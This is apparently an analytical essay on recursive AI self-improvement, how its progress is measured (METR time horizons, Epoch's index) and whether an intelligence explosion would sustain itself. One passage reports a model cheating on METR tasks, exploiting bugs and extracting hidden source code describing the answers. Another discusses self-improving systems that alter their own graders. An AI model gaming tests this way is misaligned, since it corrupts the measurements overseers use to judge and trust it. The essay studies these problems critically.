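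Good evidence supports this worry. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model trained on problems while its own judge marked the answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Chen, Wang and Qu report that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that almost all new systems of this kind check their work against something external, such as a program that runs the code.

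Salvaggio also cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering but made poor use of feedback and didn't start again when an approach had plainly failed. The experiment used only two papers, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are, and better agents may avoid them.

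The objection is strong against a loop that contains only models and much weaker against a company, where people can notice that a test has become useless and write a new one. But those people are then part of the "self" that improves, so it is no longer accurate to say that the AI improves itself.

In a robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, an agent revised a robot's skills over 123 rounds. For every skill change that the system accepted, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software. If we draw the boundary around the agent, it needed constant help from outside. If we draw it around the agent and the researchers together, the help came from inside. (The robot never completed its target task, so it is also unclear how much improvement there was to attribute to either.)

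We can always make a claim of "self-improvement" true by drawing a larger boundary around the system. Chips, factories, power stations and universities all contribute to better AI, and AI may contribute to all of them. If the boundary includes the whole economy, nearly every improvement counts as self-improvement, and the claim is no longer interesting. A writer should therefore choose the boundary before deciding whether the system improves itself, and say what crosses it.

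### What the loop changes

A loop can change anything from a line of instructions to the number of chip factories in the world. The table lists these targets from easiest to hardest to change.

| What changes | Example | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | an agent writes itself a better tool for editing files | the model's weights |
| Weights | a model trains on its own answers after a checker has removed the wrong ones | the training method |
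| Training method | an AI finds a way to train equally good models with less computing power | the chips |
| Chip design | an AI finds a better circuit for the next chip | the factories |
| Chip production | AI and robots build more chip factories | the design of the chips |

The scaffold is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and the code that decides when to stop. It is the easiest layer for an agent to change because it is mostly text and ordinary code. People can also read and undo the changes. A better scaffold lets a model do more, but the model's own abilities still limit the result.

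Changes also differ in how long they last. When a model revises an answer, the improvement usually doesn't carry over to the next task. Some systems adjust their weights for a single session. Changes to the scaffold or to a released model's weights can accumulate, which is necessary for one round of improvement to build on the last.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill group the loops by how much of this list they include. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, such as training methods and scaffolds, while the chips stay the same. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip designs. In a full-stack explosion, AI also speeds up chip production, so the number of chips grows along with their quality and the quality of the software.

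This classification is useful because each type involves different people. One company with enough chips might go through a software explosion inside its own data centres without outsiders noticing. A full-stack explosion needs factories, machinery, minerals and electricity, probably from many companies and countries, so it would be hard to hide. Each cycle of improvement would also take much longer. If someone reports an "intelligence explosion" without naming the type, it is unclear whether a government should look for it in a company's code or on building sites.

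The types describe explosions that might happen. A system that has improved its scaffold hasn't begun a software explosion merely because scaffolds are software.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest examples of a program that improves itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

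They began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The experiment then repeated these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few working descendants.
2. A language model studies the agent's test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds this feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
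4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agent could change its tools and its way of working, but not the language model, how the system chose parents, or the rules of the archive. The researchers chose the goal, which was to score well on programming tests.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original. On tasks from Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a tool that could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

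To find out how much the self-improvement mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to the others. New agents could become better programmers, but they never modified other agents. This version reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench and 28 per cent on Polyglot. So roughly three fifths of the gain on each test came without self-improvement, and letting the improved agents make the changes added another 10 or 11 percentage points.

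This is a substantial effect. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result was probably not luck. The version with a fixed modifier also levelled off sooner. But a process can keep improving for longer without speeding up, and the comparison doesn't establish that later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a better coding agent must also be better at self-improvement, because modifying one's own code is a coding task. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a good programmer may be a poor judge of which feature to add next. Researchers who built a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own test score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that they therefore guide the search with a measure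 based on a whole branch of descendants.

The gains also carry over unevenly to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Some of the agents' changes were evidently useful in general, while others helped mainly with the model they had at the time.

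### Two systems that improve other programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives the system instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Language models then suggest changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones go into a database that the next round draws from. The system also keeps some variety in the database so that it doesn't settle on a single idea too early.

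Only the candidate programs change. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that this kind of search doesn't train the language model on the problem. After a thousand rounds the model is as good at suggesting changes as it was at the start, although it has better programs to work from. The evaluator doesn't improve either. It has a fixed time budget for each candidate, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), so the computing time spent on evaluation grows in proportion to the number of suggestions. Nothing in this design would make later rounds faster than earlier ones, and they may well slow down as the easy improvements run out.

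So AlphaEvolve doesn't improve itself while it runs, but it can be part of a larger loop, because some of the programs it improves are useful for making AI. Genewein and colleagues mention faster methods of matrix multiplication, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and improvements to circuits in production chips. The loop is complete if Google uses these results to train or run a better language model and then puts that model into AlphaEvolve. Whether and how quickly that happens depends on Google as well as AlphaEvolve.

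The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" works on the training method directly. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that it ran 700 experiments overnight on Karpathy's own training code. Karpathy chose what the system would work on, and the system could change the training code. Running 700 experiments is an impressive amount of effort, but the total doesn't show how many of them led to improvements. A useful report would include that number, the size of the gains, and whether they grew or shrank during the night.

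Even 700 successful changes wouldn't make the agent that ran the experiments any better at research. To get a better researcher, someone would have to train a new agent with the improved code and have it run the next experiments.

### Whether the improver gets better

Larger gains in later rounds don't by themselves show that the system has become better at improving itself, because it may have reached a point from which improvement is easier. Suppose an early version of an agent adds 1 point to its score and a later version adds 8. The later version may be a better improver, or the early version might also have added 8 points if it had started from the later code. Gains can also shrink near the top of a test even while the improver gets better.

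Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver each work on an identical copy of the same system, with the same budget, and the results are compared. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the two versions being compared soon had different agents to improve. The experiment showed that letting the modifying agent change over a whole run helps, but not that a later agent is better than an earlier one at improving the same code.

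Of the 90 experiments in their main group, 26 come with a claim that the improver itself got better. Only four of those include a swap test with equal budgets. One is STOP, in which a program that improves other programs also improves itself. The improved version did better than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. So the same loop may work or fail depending on the model inside it.

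MetaRSI, a newer system that can change both its training process and the way it proposes changes, did better. Its original improver added 4.9 points to a test system, while an updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. Here the capacity to improve did increase, as Yudkowsky's definition requires. But this was a single comparison on coding and science problems with checkable answers. To show that such gains compound, the researchers would have to repeat the test over many generations and find that the later improver's lead keeps growing.

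Other results are less encouraging. In AIDE², researchers let two agents, one discovered by their system and one designed by people, each improve the same starting system three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers call inconclusive. ECG-RSI, which modifies its own data and training process, gained 13.07 points on seven outside tests in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third.

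Even a series of rising scores is therefore weak evidence that the improver has become better. These experiments don't rule out a system that improves itself faster and faster, since most of them are small, and researchers at the leading companies may have stronger systems they haven't described publicly.

### Who decides what counts as better

In all three of the better-known examples, people set the goal. Chen, Wang and Qu call such improvement bounded self-refinement if the test of success stays fixed and lies outside the system. In what they call open-ended RSI, the system also changes the test or the improvement mechanism, and no fixed outside standard constrains it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern the bounded kind.

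They also distinguish loops by who approves the changes. A person may review every change, or an automatic test may approve changes while people check the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system approves and applies its own changes without human review. Most current research uses the second arrangement, so "the AI improved itself without human help" is usually an exaggeration, even if nobody intervened during the experiment.

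Some newer systems change their own tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng count 14 among their 90, eight of which have no reported fixed outside standard for these changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the more careful examples, replaces its graders as it runs but checks each new one against a fixed standard. However, the panel that scored its mathematical prover included the system's own grader. With that grader removed, the prover no longer beat a human-designed one but scored about the same, 4.03 to 4.08.

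If a system can change its test, its score may rise because the system got better or because the test got easier. A reader can't tell which unless someone has scored the old and new versions of the system on the same test.

### What a description should answer

A description of a self-improving system should answer these questions:

1. What does the improving, and which people and machines belong to it?
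2. What does it change, and does it use the changed thing in the next round?
3. What stays the same?
4. Who or what decides that a change is an improvement, and can the system alter that test?
5. What work do people still do?
6. Has the improver itself got better, and what comparison supports this?

A reader can understand the Darwin Gödel Machine without deciding whether it is an example of RSI. Over about two weeks, a coding agent and its descendants produced 80 modified versions by rewriting their own tools and working methods. The language model inside them stayed the same, as did the rules for choosing which agents to modify. On a programming test that the researchers chose, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent and 39 per cent for the best version that the original agent could produce by itself.

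## Step two: choose what is being measured

Anyone who reports an intelligence explosion has to specify what is growing, because otherwise it makes no sense to ask whether the growth is accelerating. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical paper, divides claims about a singularity into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. People argue mostly about the second part.

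Ord sees two problems with measuring intelligence, the obvious candidate. First, people don't agree on what intelligence is. Second, even if they could agree on which of any two AI systems is more intelligent, they would still have to decide how to turn that ranking into numbers. Far fewer people have noticed the second problem, though changing the scale can make steady growth look like an explosion without any change in the AI.

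### What intelligence is

AI researchers mostly avoid the question by testing systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks from a particular field, and recording the share each system solves. On this view, a system is intelligent if it does well at many different things. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is instead efficiency at learning many different things. Intelligence is then capability per unit of input. Inputs may include training data, computing power and any knowledge the system starts with.

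The same change can count as a rise in intelligence under one of these definitions and a fall under another. Suppose a company trains a new model by the same method as the old one but on ten times as much data, and the average benchmark score rises from 60 to 75 per cent. The new model can do more, but its score per unit of training data is only an eighth of the old model's. The company could present this as a step towards an intelligence explosion, while someone who accepts Chollet's definition could say that intelligence had fallen.

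Even with a definition, we can't rank systems until we decide how much each ability counts, because one system may be better at proving theorems and another at planning a project. A company that makes that decision after seeing the results can often put its own model first.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

Elo ratings rank chess players in a way that few people dispute. In the model behind these ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If we ignore draws, a player ten times as strong as an opponent wins ten games for every one lost. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

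Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing the same opponent, who never improves:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won has almost stopped growing. Ord notes that some papers contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with progress in other fields, when they could equally have used the odds and called the chess progress exponential.

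How fast general ability appears to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch's estimate, the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which is linear growth. But Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as e to the power of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.718, and 15 points multiply it by about 3.3 million. Their figures also imply that a gain of 15 points takes about ten times as much effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The same year's progress can therefore be reported as 15 points, a factor of about ten or a factor of about 3.3 million.

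Cunningham and colleagues use this scale to calculate whether the loop sustains itself, not to claim that AI becomes millions of times more intelligent every year. They point out that the choice of scale cancels out in that calculation. On a more stretched scale, better algorithms raise capability by a larger percentage, but each percentage point of capability then contributes proportionately less to research. Outside that calculation, readers can learn almost nothing from the factor of 3.3 million. If the ECI had risen by 14 points instead of 15, the factor would have been only 1.2 million.

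### How METR builds the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces a measure that looks easier to interpret because its unit is hours. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
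2. Skilled people do the tasks as fast as they can. METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task, or relies on an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

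The curve gives the odds of success on a task as (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the odds are even on a two-hour task, two to one on a one-hour task, and one to two on a four-hour task. This is the chess model again, with tasks as the opponents, the horizon as the player's strength, and the logarithm of the horizon as the Elo rating.

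*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon therefore grew exponentially in hours, while its logarithm grew linearly. A post called *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees this pattern whenever a new model solves one more task. A commenter replies that the suspicious choice is the logarithmic scale, and that six years of data and similar trends in other datasets still support exponential growth. The commenter has the better argument, because the choice of curve doesn't determine how many months pass before the next model solves that extra task. But neither the post nor the commenter explains why hours, rather than their logarithm, should be the natural unit of ability.

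A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model with that horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR compares models with someone who is new to the job, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee who knew the project would need less time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

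### Why long horizons are unreliable

To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it. Version 1.1 of its suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had sped up. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

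At this end of the scale, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that if Opus 4.6 is given a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though its results are better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length. If we instead leave out the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon falls to about 7 hours. The task lengths are uncertain too. Where METR had to estimate them, it thinks four in five estimates were within a factor of four of the true value.

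Even a single set of runs can produce very different horizons. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

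| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing the scoring rule alone can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress. A report of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is therefore of little use unless it states which scoring rule was used.

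METR published new results in November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour warning was about the older suite, so it doesn't rule out these figures. But longer tasks are harder to time, and METR again had to estimate how long people would need.

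### What a change of scale leaves alone

Ord rescues part of the vocabulary. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense. Suppose an AI's score is squared every year:

| Measure | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10 million billion |
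| Zeros in the score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Times the zeros have doubled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The score grows faster than any exponential, the number of zeros grows exponentially, and the last row grows linearly. So whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on which row we choose. But no row ever reaches infinity, and if one did, the other two would reach it on the same date. Measures like these therefore agree about whether growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity by a particular date.

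Hardly anyone expects a real measure of AI to become infinite, so it helps little that similar measures give the same answer about whether that happens. People more often claim that growth is faster than exponential, and similar measures can give different answers about that. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the scale, and preferably choose it before the results come in.

Some comparisons don't need a scale. Suppose a company takes 12 months to get from one model to a better one, and has good evidence that it would have taken 30 months without AI's help. Comparing these times only requires agreement that the second model is better. Both times stay the same whether we measure the models by ECI, by e to the power of the ECI, or by anything else that ranks them in the same order.

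The spacing of the scale does matter if the company says it made as much progress this year as in the previous three, because that claim compares different stretches of the scale. Suppose its ECI score rose by 5 points in each of those three years and by 15 points this year. The claim is true on the index, but on the exponential scale this year's gain is millions of times as large as the previous three years' gains combined.

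### Infinity through reliability

Ord's rule doesn't help when one measure can reach infinity while another stays finite. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time fails once in 10 tries, at 99 per cent once in 100, and at 99.9 per cent once in 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent, the number of tries per failure is infinite, though the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

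This can look exactly like an explosion. Suppose the success rate rises by 2 percentage points a month:

| Month | Success rate | Tries per failure | Growth in tries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 3 | 96% | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50 | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

Someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that growth accelerated towards infinity and reached it in the fifth month, but the success rate shows steady progress on a test that the system has now finished.

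Ord compares this with an episode in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, called a coordinate singularity, came from the coordinates he had used and that other coordinates removed it. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole.

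He thinks METR's time horizon could also produce a coordinate singularity. An infinite horizon would mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the suite, whatever their length. It might still be unable to learn on the job, learn from a few examples or have original ideas. A finite suite could produce an infinite horizon even sooner. If a model passed every attempt at all 228 tasks, there would be no failures to bring the curve down to 50 per cent, so METR could keep improving the fit by moving the horizon further out. The estimate of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol was already nine times the length of the longest task.

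METR fitted several curves to the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. The comparison doesn't include the later models that prompted the latest talk of acceleration.

### More researchers or better ones

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion avoid these difficulties by leaving intelligence out. Ord explains that these models start with AI that can already do research as well as a person, and then track how efficiently it uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

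In such a model, a company that starts with 1,000 AI researchers has about a million after ten doublings, but none of them is more intelligent than the first thousand. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues is also about efficiency. A million competent researchers could change the world a great deal, but a reader who hears "intelligence explosion" will probably imagine a machine that understands things no person can, and these models don't predict one.

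Ord considers them a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that brought more progress. He adds that nobody using this approach has modelled an actual explosion of intelligence.

Efficiency has one great advantage as a measure. If an algorithm needs half as much computing power to do the same job, everyone can agree that it is twice as efficient. But we still have to say which job. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which better algorithms had made 700 times as efficient by 2026. They also cite estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and 98.

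### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even unlimited efficiency might not make AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance on problems without such answers might level off, however much computing power a company has.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capability, which helps AI improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which helps it do other work. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while growth in broad capability slows.

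Suppose efficiency doubles in twelve months, then again in six, then again in three. Each doubling also raises AI's score on a test of ordinary office work, but the gains shrink from 9 points to 3 to 1 because suitable training data are running out. The office score therefore rises by 0.75 points a month during the first doubling, 0.5 during the second and 0.33 during the third. An engineer who tracks efficiency can correctly say that AI progress is accelerating, while a manager who tracks the office score can correctly say that it is slowing.

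Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to reach other work that is easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics, so we might see solutions to famous mathematical problems alongside slow progress in messier fields. They admit that the division between narrow and broad is too clean, since a narrow system might, for example, discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would then help with everything.

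Current measurements also suggest that ability is uneven. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon shrinks to between 7 and 18 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. These data cover one company over a few months and depend on which tasks its staff chose to hand over.

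In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to ways the tasks differ from real work, which METR itself acknowledges: a computer marks every task, no task involves working with others, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. This is a strong objection to using the horizon as a measure of broad capability. It is a weaker objection to using the horizon to judge whether AI can speed up AI research, because much of that research consists of code whose results a computer can check.

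In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is an ordinary part of AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Some of the abilities that recursive self-improvement needs may therefore be as hard to check and train as the abilities it doesn't need.

METR has also tried to measure narrow capability more directly, in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR used a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between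 $0 and $3,300, so even the best was worth using only for small improvements. The estimate for people is very uncertain and this is only one contest, but the results give a more modest picture of AI's research ability than a chart on which the time horizon doubles every few months.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers tried in 2010 to argue for an explosion without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. He had already conceded that if his original argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for a rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. His answer was to consider only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. The new argument replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H:

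1. G amplifies itself. If one system has more G than another, it is better at creating systems with G, by at least the same proportion.
2. We can create a system with more G than we have.
3. H is a capacity that we care about, and a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H.
4. So unless something prevents it, G will rise far above the human level, and H will too.

For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. This avoids the dispute over how to define intelligence. It also separates the capacity that drives the loop from the capacities we care about, much as Cunningham and colleagues later separated narrow from broad.

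Whether premise 1 holds still depends on the scale, because the premise is about proportions. Suppose every system can create one with ten times its own G. A system with a G of 100 can create one with 1,000, and a system with 10,000 can create one with 100,000. The second system has 100 times as much G and is 100 times as good at creating it, so the premise holds. If we measure the same systems by the logarithm of G, the first has 2 and can create a system with 3, while the second has 4 and can create one with 5. On this scale, the second has twice as much G but is only 1.67 times as good at creating it, so the premise fails.

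A capacity can also meet the premise without being very interesting. Let G be the number of tries per failure, and let it rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000 in successive generations. G explodes, but the success rate rises only from 90 to 99.9 per cent. It therefore matters whether H rises too, and premise 3 sets no rate for that. Suppose each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, and H starts at 50 points and gains one point whenever G grows tenfold. H will eventually pass any level we name, as the premise requires, but it will take about 1,200 generations to double.

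So the argument is logically valid, but an explosion in G could leave H almost unchanged for centuries. Chalmers accepts that how closely different capacities go together is an open question. He suspects that enough of them do, partly because a system that lacks a capacity may still be good at creating systems that have it. An AI could perhaps design a wise successor without being wise itself, but it would need some way to tell wise answers from foolish ones. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in another of METR's November tests. Later models may do better, but we would need a reason to expect this from their programming ability alone.

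## Step three: work out whether the loop sustains itself

An acceleration in AI progress sustains itself only if it would continue without additional researchers or chips. Economists developed a standard way to work this out long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Crowding and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to the efficiency of AI algorithms, A. In its usual form, the model is a single equation:

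dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the improvement that researchers add in a short time, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The two exponents determine whether the loop sustains itself.

The first, λ, describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so λ is probably lower. If it is 0.5, doubling the staff produces 41 per cent more progress.

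The second, φ, describes how past progress affects further progress. Better algorithms may give researchers better tools, but researchers may also have used up the easy improvements. If φ is 1, each 10 per cent improvement is as hard to find as the last, and if φ is below 1, each is harder. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, its percentage growth rate has halved. If λ is also 0.5, the company would have to quadruple its number of researchers to restore the old rate. The number of researchers therefore has to grow as fast as efficiency does to keep the growth rate steady.

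A fixed human staff can make faster and faster progress only if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. So if AI contributed nothing and companies stopped hiring, we should expect algorithmic progress to slow.

### When AI supplies the labour

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) include AI in the research workforce. They assume the AI can fully replace a human researcher and runs on a fixed number of chips. The number of AI copies grows in proportion to A, so once they greatly outnumber human researchers, the growth rate depends on A^(λ + φ − 1).

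Progress can now accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find, because the workforce may grow faster than the difficulty. This happens if λ + φ is greater than 1. In the table, efficiency initially grows by 10 per cent a month.

| λ + φ | Growth rate at the start | After one doubling of efficiency | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 8.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
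| 1.2 | 10% | 11.5% | 40% |

In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, which corresponds to a sum of about 1.4. If the sum stayed above 1 forever, efficiency in the equation would become infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that this also requires the generation time, the time taken to go once round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero.

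Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss the hypothesis that an AI able to do all of AI research would start such a runaway loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues summarise Eth and Davidson's evidence on software as implying that past progress would not have accelerated without some additional loop of this kind. Whitfill and Wu cite other estimates suggesting that λ + φ might exceed 1, but these estimates are imperfect and vary from field to field.

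More recently, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas could be getting harder to find the whole time in the last row of the table. To tell whether an explosion would happen, we need to know how much harder ideas are getting to find and how much research the additional AIs would do.

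### Multiplying along the loop

Real companies don't have an AI that can replace every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent.

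The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the research effort, then the effort grows by 0.6 per cent. If each 1 per cent of research effort supports 1 per cent more efficiency, the loop has a strength of 0.6.

The last of these elasticities is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which already allows for both crowding and harder ideas. With both exponents at 0.5 it is exactly 1. There are three possible outcomes if the company adds no people or chips:

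- If the strength is below one, the percentage growth rate falls over time.
- If it is exactly one, the growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential.
- If it is above one, the growth rate rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

AI may contribute a lot to research even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself (a strength below one). At a strength of 0.9, progress is much faster than it would be without AI and slows down much later. A company can also keep speeding up by buying more chips.

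### The 15 and 9 per cent calculation

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on all three steps. They estimate that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, Epoch's combined benchmark score. This measure rises by about 6.5 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to the research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add for the loop to sustain itself. Each 1 per cent rise in capability would have to add about 0.15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5) to the research effort.

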